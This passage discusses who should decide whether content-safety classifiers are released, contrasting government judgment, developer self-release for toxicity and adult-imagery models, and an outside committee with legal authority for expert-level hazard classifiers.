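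Governments can judge some classifiers better than others. They hold secret information about weapons, and they can give a testing body lawful access to images of child abuse. But they are poor judges of policy-following classifiers, because a government that wants to monitor its critics has a strong reason to approve one that identifies them well.

For toxicity and adult imagery, where a mistake does limited harm and similar models are already public, letting developers decide whether to release a classifier has little downside, provided they publish their tests and baseline. For expert-level hazard classifiers, the people at risk have no say in the developer's decision, so there is a strong case for an outside committee with access to the sensitive evidence. IBBIS already has such a committee for biological data, but it controls only the material researchers choose to give it. A committee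 would need authority from a law or a contract to stop a developer from publishing its own weights.
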